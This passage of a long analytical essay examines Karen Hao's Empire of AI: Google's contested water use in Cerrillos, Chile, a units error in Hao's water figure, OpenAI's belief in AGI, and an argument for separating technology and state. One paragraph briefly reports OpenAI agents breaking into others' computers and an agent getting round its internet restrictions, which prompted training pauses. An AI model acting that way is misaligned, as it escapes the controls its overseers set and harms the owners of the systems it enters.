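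The water authority also had doubts but dropped them, according to a 2024 judgment by Santiago's environmental court, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental. Google's model showed water levels falling by 60 centimetres, and on 31 January 2020 the authority wrote that it could not rule out significant harm. When the regulator asked for clarification, the authority answered on 7 February that the project would apparently make no difference. It reasoned that the earlier owners of the water rights had never paid the fee for leaving them unused, so they had presumably been pumping the same water already. The authority admitted that nobody had confirmed this in the field and called Google's information deficient. On 24 February a regional commission approved the $200 million centre. The commission took 50 minutes to approve that project and two others, according to La Tercera's *Google Chile*.

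### One resident's lawsuit

Fourteen residents and the district council challenged the permit in court. In February 2022, Google proposed cooling the servers with air instead of water. The council and 13 of the residents then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*. Claudia Fuentes Lizama continued the case alone, although Google said she no longer lived in Cerrillos.

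The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental ruled partly in her favour on 26 February 2024. The company argued that the dispute about water had become pointless, but the judges replied that the regulator's view of the new cooling system did not alter the original permit. They found that officials had relied on a guess about past pumping and had left out climate change, which mattered because the aquifer was already so vulnerable. Officials therefore lacked the evidence to rule out harm to the aquifer, though the judges did not decide that the centre would cause it. They annulled part of the permit and barred construction until officials had reassessed the effect on water.

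Google gave up the permit that September but kept the same site. Associated Press' *Google says it will rethink its plans for a big data center* quotes the company as saying, "A new process will start from scratch."

Google's Chilean subsidiary began the new process on 17 June 2026 by asking the regulator whether an air-cooled centre on the 23-hectare site would need an environmental assessment. Google said it had not yet decided to build, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google retoma su plan para un data center en Cerrillos* (2026). On 16 October the regulator answered that the centre did not need an assessment. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) explains that a rule in force since January had raised the limit from 80 to 1,000 tonnes for flammable material stored on a site without an assessment. Google plans to keep about 696 tonnes of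 diesel there for 44 backup generators. Another agency can still order an assessment.

In November, MOSACAT took its objections to a committee of the regional council and asked for funding for an independent study. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that the group warned of noise, trapped heat and diesel leaking into the aquifer. The group still cited heavy water use, which is hard to reconcile with 63 cooling units that use no water.

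### A thousand times too large

According to *Empire of AI*, the data centre could use "more than one thousand times" as much water in a year as all the residents of Cerrillos consumed. Andy Masley, a blogger, went through the calculation in the book's endnote and showed why it couldn't be right. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) called the figure the largest error he had ever found in a popular book.

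The court confirms that the maximum flow in Google's model was 169 litres a second. Pumping at that rate for a year (31,536,000 seconds) would take 5,329,584,000 litres. Hao's endnote gave the district's 2019 consumption as 5,097,946 litres, which makes the pumping figure about 1,045 times as large.

But 5,097,946 litres shared among 88,000 people over 365 days is only 0.16 litres each a day, about two-thirds of a cup, which is too little to live on. If the figure is in cubic metres (1,000 litres each), it comes to 159 litres each a day, a normal amount for household use, and the multiple falls to 1.045. Masley also suggested checking the claim against Chile's population. A thousand times the water used by 88,000 people would supply 88 million, more than four times the number who live there.

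Hao replied in the comments under Masley's post by 17 November 2025, six months after the book came out. The number came from the municipal water utility's answer to a freedom-of-information request. She told Masley that it had seemed strange to her at the time, and that she had asked a Chilean colleague to find out whether the utility meant cubic metres. The utility never answered. Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story told her the number was right, so she printed it. She had thought of the correct explanation but deferred to other people, when she could have settled the matter herself by dividing the number by the population.

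Hao acknowledged the error on Twitter later that month and published a formal correction on 17 December. Masley had at first assumed that she mixed up the units herself. Hao (2025) attributes the error to the document, which she reproduces and which labels figures in cubic metres as "litros de agua" (litres of water). She accepted that she should have checked whether the figures made sense and took full responsibility. The new sentence says that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". The day after the correction, Masley added a note to his post praising her for her directness.

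### Why the corrected figures still differ

Hao's corrected multiple is 1.05, while Masley's is 0.22. They differ because Masley estimated how much water the centre would actually use and compared it with all the water the utility sells, instead of with household use in Cerrillos.

Masley argued that companies apply for enough water to run every server on the hottest day, but normally use much less. Google's site at The Dalles in Oregon was allowed to draw about the same maximum as the Chilean centre and used roughly 20% of it. He therefore expected the Chilean centre to use about one million gallons a day. The local utility sells 54.1 billion litres a year to homes and businesses in an area of about 650,000 people. He calculated that the centre would add 3% to that, as much as 19,500 people use, or 22% of the population of Cerrillos.

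His own calculation also contains an error. A million gallons a day is about 3.8 million litres, or 1.39 billion litres a year, but he printed 1.767 billion. This overstates the data centre's water use, which works against his case, and without the error his method gives about 0.19. His headline claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500 combines a factor of 1,000 from a mistake in the units with a factor of 4.5 that comes mostly from his assumption about actual use, which she could reasonably reject.

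Hao rejected it, arguing that researchers have no agreed discount for a centre that doesn't exist yet and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the water limit for its three data centres there by 48%, citing hotter weather. Hao's wording, "could use", is accurate for a maximum, though many readers will take it as a forecast.

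Google's Quilicura data centre, across town from the planned one, is a better basis for a forecast than a single site in Oregon. Google said that the Quilicura centre used about 458 million litres of water in 2024, according to Radio Polar's *El agua que usa la inteligencia artificial también proviene de Chile* (2026). Antena 3's *O ţară în care este secetă de 15 ani îşi pierde apa* reports that Google has rights to 50 litres a second there. That is 1.58 billion litres a year, so the centre used about 29% of its limit. The table shows what the same share would mean in Cerrillos.

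| Estimate | Data centre's use in a year | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's book as first printed | 5.33 billion litres (maximum) | Household use in Cerrillos, given as 5.1 million litres | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion litres (maximum) | Household use in Cerrillos, 5.1 billion litres | 1.05 |
| Quilicura's share of its limit | 1.55 billion litres | Household use in Cerrillos, 5.1 billion litres | 0.30 |
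| Masley | 1.77 billion litres (should be 1.39) | The utility's total sales, per resident | 0.22 |

Masley is probably closer to what the water-cooled centre would have used in an ordinary year, but Hao's maximum is plausible. The Google data centre with the highest water use, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, enough to supply the homes of about 64,000 people in Cerrillos.

None of these multiples measures the danger that worried the court. Hao describes the water as potable, and Masley gives it as a share of the municipal supply, but Google intended to pump groundwater from its own wells. Its neighbours also depend on groundwater, so the wells could still have affected them. The effect would have depended on how quickly the aquifer refills and on whether the earlier owners of the rights had really been pumping. Google's wells would have changed little if those owners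 had been pumping, but otherwise they would have added as much as 169 litres a second to the demand on an aquifer that officials had already judged overcommitted.

### Corn, golf and trade secrets

Hao made a second correction on the same day. She had written in her book that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, just after stressing that data centres need drinkable water. The researchers she cited, at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated how much water AI would withdraw from rivers or other sources. Power stations withdraw most of this water and return most of what they take. Masley pointed out that the same researchers expected only about a tenth as much to evaporate, and calculated that only 3% of the total would be drinking water. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity.

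The same problem affects newer estimates. *The dirty parts of the computing world, revisited* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) cites a June 2026 TIME report on a United Nations warning that AI could use as much water as 1.3 billion people by 2030. That comparison could be alarming or fairly harmless, depending on whether it counts water that power stations put back.

Masley also disputed passages that Hao did not change. While OpenAI was training GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centres there used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month, 6% of the local district's supply. He calculated that 14 acres of corn need as much. But most Iowa corn is watered by rain, while the data centres drew on the same supply as people's homes. His comparison for Arizona is stronger. A research group expected data centres in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, to use 905 million gallons in 2025,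 while the county's golf courses use 29 billion. He says he has not found any place in America where a data centre's normal operation has harmed access to water.

Masley leads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C. His position complicates the White House's portrait of effective altruists as people bent on slowing AI down, though it has no bearing on whether his division by 88,000 is correct. In an article for WIRED that Undark (2025) republished, Molly Taft reported that an industry lobby group had approvingly shared one of his posts about energy prices, and that he denies taking the industry's money. He described himself to her as "just some guy" and not an expert. By July 2026, the podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) was introducing him as the most influential debunker of myths about data centres.

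The experts Taft consulted agreed with much of what he said. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told her that water for data centres is not a national crisis in the United States, but will be a big problem in places that are already short of it. Jonathan Koomey, a longtime researcher of computers' energy use, thought people tend to exaggerate computing's environmental effects, but he wanted officials to examine each project separately. He said that water prices and rules often date from a time when water was more plentiful.

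Secrecy makes such an examination difficult. The Dalles, the Oregon city where Masley got his 20%, spent months in a legal battle with the newspaper The Oregonian because it regarded Google's water use as a trade secret. In Uruguay, the environment ministry withheld the figure for another planned Google centre, two million gallons a day, until a sociology researcher, Daniel Pena, won a lawsuit in March 2023. Masley thinks the centre would have used about 0.3% of what Montevideo's water system supplies, and even the full two million gallons would have been about 1.5%. These percentages are reassuring, but nobody in Montevideo could have calculated them while the figure was secret.

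Other cities are more open. Officials in Quincy, Washington, readily gave a reporter 27 pages of records. Puck's *Inside the AI Boom's Hidden Water Footprint* used them to show that a handful of operators had withdrawn nearly 180 million gallons in 2023, though three of the companies used hardly any. Sometimes even the supplier doesn't know how much water a data centre uses. Ars Technica's *Data center guzzled 30 million gallons of water and nobody noticed* (2026) reports on one whose use went unnoticed for months.

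In September 2026, the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio asked how much water the country's data centres use and answered "not so much for now", as reproduced in GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) reports that Chile has 36 working data centres and 34 more planned, most of them around Santiago. Rodrigo Vallejos, a law student and campaigner in Quilicura, estimated in 2022 that the four largest operators there together used about 1.5 billion litres a year. That would supply roughly 26,000 people at the rate Cerrillos households use water. A protected wetland nearby has dried up, but drought and other industries have also lowered the water table. Vallejos complained to The Guardian, in a report summarised by Antena 3, that neither the companies nor the authorities say exactly how much water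 anyone extracts.

### How much the error damages the imperial argument

The mistake seriously weakened Hao's case in Chile. Taking as much water as a thousand towns would look like plunder by almost any standard, but a data centre that takes as much as one town, or a third of that, is a very large industrial customer. Four fact-checkers and six months of readers missed the error, many of them presumably because the claim fitted what they already thought of the companies.

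Masley also disputes the central story of Hao's chapter, which describes torture and plunder under colonial rule and presents the data centres as a continuation of it. He argues that this story is false if Chile and Uruguay were simply trading some water for an industry they could tax. But a trade can be good for a country's treasury and bad for the people living beside the wells, so the quantity of water isn't enough to decide whether he is right. It also matters who agreed to the trade and what they knew.

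The court file supports Hao on that point better than her own figure did. Officials refused the residents a consultation and approved the wells after the water authority reversed its position within a week, based on a guess. Taft makes a related argument about consent. She thinks people who never worry about the water used to make a burger object to AI's water use because they haven't accepted that AI is worth it, and because AI companies, unlike golf clubs, win policy concessions from presidents by promising to reshape society.

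The file also shows the limits of the comparison with empire. Google bought its water rights under Chilean law, and Chilean officials let it use them until a Chilean court stopped it at the request of one resident. Chile's government has also courted the industry with a national plan for data centres. The new rule on storing diesel suits Google's plans very well, but it would be evidence of imperial power only if someone showed that the company had asked for it. Kenyan workers allege that technology companies asked for their country's labour bill.

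Residents got Google to change its design. If Google builds the centre as now planned, it will cool the servers with air and pump no groundwater for cooling, though air cooling generally needs more electricity. Under October's ruling, nobody has to carry out the environmental study that people in Cerrillos have been asking for since 2019.

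## Belief in artificial general intelligence inside OpenAI

Karen Hao thinks that AI companies need a belief to justify taking so much data, labour and water, and that AGI provides one. European empires claimed to offer their subjects a chance of heaven instead of hell. Hao told Hendrix that AI companies make the same offer, each claiming that only it has the scientific and moral clarity to deliver it. Her comparison with empire therefore depends partly on a comparison with religion.

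In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao says that "quasi-religious movements" have grown up in Silicon Valley, with two factions. "Boomers" expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers" expect it to destroy humanity. According to Hao, both think AGI is possible and close, and conclude that they should control it themselves. Yudkowsky doesn't fit this description, because he wants nobody to build it.

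### Hao's evidence

Hao's oldest piece of evidence is a blog post from 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. In *Successful people*, Altman repeated a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then a senior executive at Microsoft, that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and the most successful create religions. Altman added that the best founders are "on a mission to create something closer to a religion" and eventually find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Hao put his remark at the front of her book. On Democracy Now! she quoted it loosely, as his conclusion that the best way to build a religion is to build a company. Her version is close, but it presents a remark about why founders succeed as advice on starting a religion. Altman's practical point was that big companies seldom come from pivots, in which a start-up drops its first idea for another.

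The post is good evidence that Altman understood early how useful a mission can be, but it doesn't mention AI and reveals little about what he believes.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI and undertook to make it benefit everyone. It also promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Hao's 2020 profile of the company for MIT Technology Review described an internal pay ladder that required staff at one grade to "understand and internalize" the charter and staff at a higher grade to hold others to it. Hao also wrote that Greg Brockman, one of the founders, recited the charter like scripture over lunch. She saw the pay ladder and heard the recital, but "scripture" is her interpretation. Brockman told her that he knew the lines because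 he had spent so long drafting them. Many companies without a creed also assess staff on company values.

The best-known stories concern Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that he had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party. They also reported that, at a retreat for the company's leaders, he set fire to a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an AI that didn't share its makers' goals. The story of the chant is well supported, because a roomful of people heard it and employees made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal chat. For the effigy, Hao and Warzel cited two unnamed people "familiar with the event", who may not have been there.

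Even if both accounts are accurate, their meaning is open to dispute. The chant at the party may have been partly a joke. Sutskever burned the figure of a dangerous machine to remind executives what kind of product they must not build, which is closer to smashing an idol than to worshipping one.

The accounts closest to religious belief come from Hao's interviews with staff. In an extract from her book, a researcher recalled a meeting in 2023 at which Sutskever said, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Two other people confirmed that he often talked about a bunker. His reason was secular: governments might fight over the technology, and the scientists would need protection. The same researcher told Hao that some colleagues, including Sutskever, expected AGI to bring a rapture, and meant it literally. This is one person's description of what other people believed.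 Hao interviewed enough people to establish that there were fervent believers, but not how common they were, because people who agree to talk to a reporter aren't a random sample.

Hao also uses the two factions to explain why OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Sworn testimony has since complicated that explanation. In a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's turn from charity to business, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the board. In it he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. A board could fire a chief executive for that whatever it believed about AGI, though directors who feared AGI would have had an extra reason to want an honest one.

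### Whether AGI has a scientific basis

Hao told Democracy Now! that AGI is not "scientifically grounded". She said there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build it, so the conviction that it will arrive soon rests purely on belief. She does not distinguish between what the term means, when AGI might arrive, and whether machines are getting closer to it.

People disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard shifts over time, because work loses economic value once a machine can do it cheaply. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. A company can earn that much without AGI,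 as Google's parent company roughly did in 2024, mostly from advertising. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In August he said that AGI was "not a super useful term".

"AGI" is a vague term, but it can still refer to something real. Biologists have argued for a century about what a species is without doubting that tigers exist. The vagueness lets a company declare that it has reached AGI, or put off declaring it, whenever that is convenient. OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have recognised this, because in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

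OpenAI's researchers had more than faith to support their belief in AGI. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text, called its loss, falls smoothly as the computation used in training rises. The loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But nobody knows what loss a model would need to outperform a lawyer or a nurse, so nobody can use the formula to calculate when AGI will arrive.

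Capabilities are easier to measure, and they rose steeply in 2026. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software and 99.9% in a version that used OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in view.

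OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation replied that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, although it had put "AGI" in the test's name. Its caution was reasonable, because a model that works out unfamiliar games can evidently learn something new, but the games are tiny and nobody's livelihood depends on them.

Astra doesn't clearly meet OpenAI's definition either. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do a few days' worth of well-defined research while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The intern is impressive but not "highly autonomous", and most economically valuable work isn't AI research.

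Hao's complaint about dates and definitions has therefore held up better than her claim that there is no evidence. Measurements now support the belief that machines will eventually do most paid work, but they don't justify certainty that this will happen by a particular year.

### Conviction, recruitment or ordinary company talk

Other critics doubt that the executives believe what they say. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) regards their apocalyptic talk as misdirection. He says Altman and Dario Amodei behave like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else ought to prevent.

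Protesters also disagree about whether talk of human extinction is marketing. *More and more, and everyone loses* (Wachspress, 2026) describes a meeting with three members of Stop AI outside the Oakland courthouse where *Musk v. Altman* went to trial. One said she was there because AI would cause human extinction. Wachspress asked whether the companies might want her to believe that, since comparing software to the Terminator makes it sound cooler. A second protester quickly agreed that it was a marketing ploy, but the other two were unmoved.

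Hao gives a more specific version of the strategic explanation. She says that when Altman helped to found OpenAI, he could not match Google's money or head start, so he chose a charity with a grand mission to attract researchers and public goodwill. An email that OpenAI published in 2024 partly supports her. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". He saw openness as a way to recruit, but he also assumed that OpenAI would build something too powerful to share.

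In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and objected to a company structure that might let him become the dictator. Private messages like these are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, because the writers had no public to impress. People who regarded AGI as a sales pitch would hardly have argued with one another about who might rule the world with it. Wanting to save the world is also compatible with wanting to get rich. In a diary from the same year, which the court unsealed in 2026, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

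Altman also took the idea seriously before he had an AI company to promote. In *Technology predictions*, he listed confident statements that had proved wrong, such as a French surgeon's view that painless surgery was an absurd dream, and included the dismissal of superhuman machine intelligence among them. The list also includes a forecast that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014, so Altman knew that enthusiasts get things wrong too.

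A more mundane explanation is that Silicon Valley talks this way about everything. Canopy Forum cites *Work Pray Code* (2022), in which the sociologist Carolyn Chen found, in research done before ChatGPT appeared, that technology companies borrowed religious trappings to make employees more productive without paying them more. Altman wrote in *Super successful companies* that such companies can explain their vision "in a few clear words", and "AGI that benefits all of humanity" fits that description. But companies don't usually warn customers that their product might kill them. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026).

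The table shows roughly how likely each behaviour would be if one of these explanations were the main one. The last row is hypothetical.

| Behaviour | Sincere conviction | Recruitment and fundraising | Ordinary company talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chant at a staff party | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Private emails about an AGI dictatorship | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A public warning about losing control | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
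| A pause in training after a serious breach | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| A pause with no breach, while rivals carry on | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 risked letting competitors get ahead, but they do not settle whether people inside the company believe in artificial general intelligence. Its agents had already broken into other people's computers, which would give a company reason to pause whatever it believed about AGI. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. After another agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, it paused most work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October.

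The promise in the charter would be a harder test of belief. If OpenAI concluded that a careful rival was about to reach AGI, it would have to stop competing, which would not help it raise money. OpenAI has not announced any such step. Sutskever left in 2024 to found a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That is consistent with sincere belief, but he didn't sacrifice much, since investors gave him billions of dollars.

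Some of the people Hao describes agree with part of her criticism. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020, complained in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He called it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms" and avoided the term AGI because of its science-fiction associations. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* warned against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious" way, an adjective Hao also uses. Amodei doesn't apply this criticism to himself, though he also runs a company on the theory that it should be the one to build advanced AI.

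After the firebomb attack on his home in April 2026, Altman wrote that he welcomed "good-faith criticism" and still believed that technology could make the future "unbelievably good". He also wrote that the wish to control AGI makes people do crazy things, and compared it to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels. He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody controls it. Altman thus conceded much of what Hao says about the effects of belief in AGI, but OpenAI still decides who gets its strongest models.

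People at OpenAI probably differ in how sincerely they believe in artificial general intelligence. Hao told Hendrix that Altman is a gifted storyteller who works out what each listener needs to hear. If so, the company could have researchers who truly believe and a chief executive who finds their belief useful, whether or not he shares it.

### A separation of technology and state

If belief in AGI is a creed, the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to establish a religion, offers a model for keeping it away from government power. Law professors Claudia Haupt of Northeastern University and Margaret Hu of William & Mary have argued for a similar separation of technology and state. According to Canopy Forum, they see technology firms as akin to a religious establishment.

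In a 2025 talk announced in VCU Humanities Center's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2025), Hu argued that governments and companies are putting AI systems to use together, almost invisibly, and that the companies operate nearly as separate sovereigns. She wants to separate the "AI State", which governs corporate interests, from the State, which governs public interests. According to William & Mary Law School's *Professor Margaret Hu Joins the Washington Signal Lunch Hour Podcast*, private contractors build and run many of the systems that officials use to flag suspects and assess risks. Hu warns that a person can hardly challenge a decision when nobody can explain how the system reached it, and that using contractors makes it less clear who is answerable under the Constitution.

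None of this requires anyone to believe in AGI. If every executive were a cynic, the contractors would have just as much power.

The 1982 Supreme Court case *Larkin v. Grendel's Den* suggests how the analogy might work. Massachusetts had let churches veto liquor licences for premises within 500 feet. The Court struck down the law because it gave churches a power that belongs to government. On the same principle, a state could not let an AI company decide which of its competitors may build a data centre.

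The main difficulty is that the First Amendment restrains governments, while companies mostly invoke it as holders of rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show its users as protected expression. An essay about the case on the Balkinization blog, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025), argues that the law rests on the assumption that only governments censor, and so protects large digital companies instead of their users.

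Comparing the companies to churches could strengthen them. *From Gods to Google*, in the Yale Law Journal, recounts how the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a web designer who did not want to make sites for same-sex weddings, and technology companies immediately used the ruling to fight state regulation. Religious status might give them another argument. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Court held that a belief can count as religious if it fills the place of God in the believer's life. If belief in AGI qualified, a company might ask for an exemption from safety rules on grounds of conscience. It might do so even without sincere believers, because corporate officers may decide that they owe it to their shareholders to make such claims, as *After Smith Falls* warns.

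Governments can get some of what Haupt and Hu want without deciding what a religion is. They can refuse to buy a system whose decisions nobody can explain, and require audits in their contracts. The Balkinization essay would confine the *Moody* ruling to services that resemble social media feeds, which would leave governments free to impose non-discrimination rules on other parts of the digital infrastructure.

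Separating technology and state would also limit the state, just as separating church and state protects churches. On the podcast Bite-Sized Business Law, Hu discussed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon tried to blacklist it. A separation would have protected Anthropic from that pressure, but a strict one would also have kept it from selling Claude to the Pentagon.
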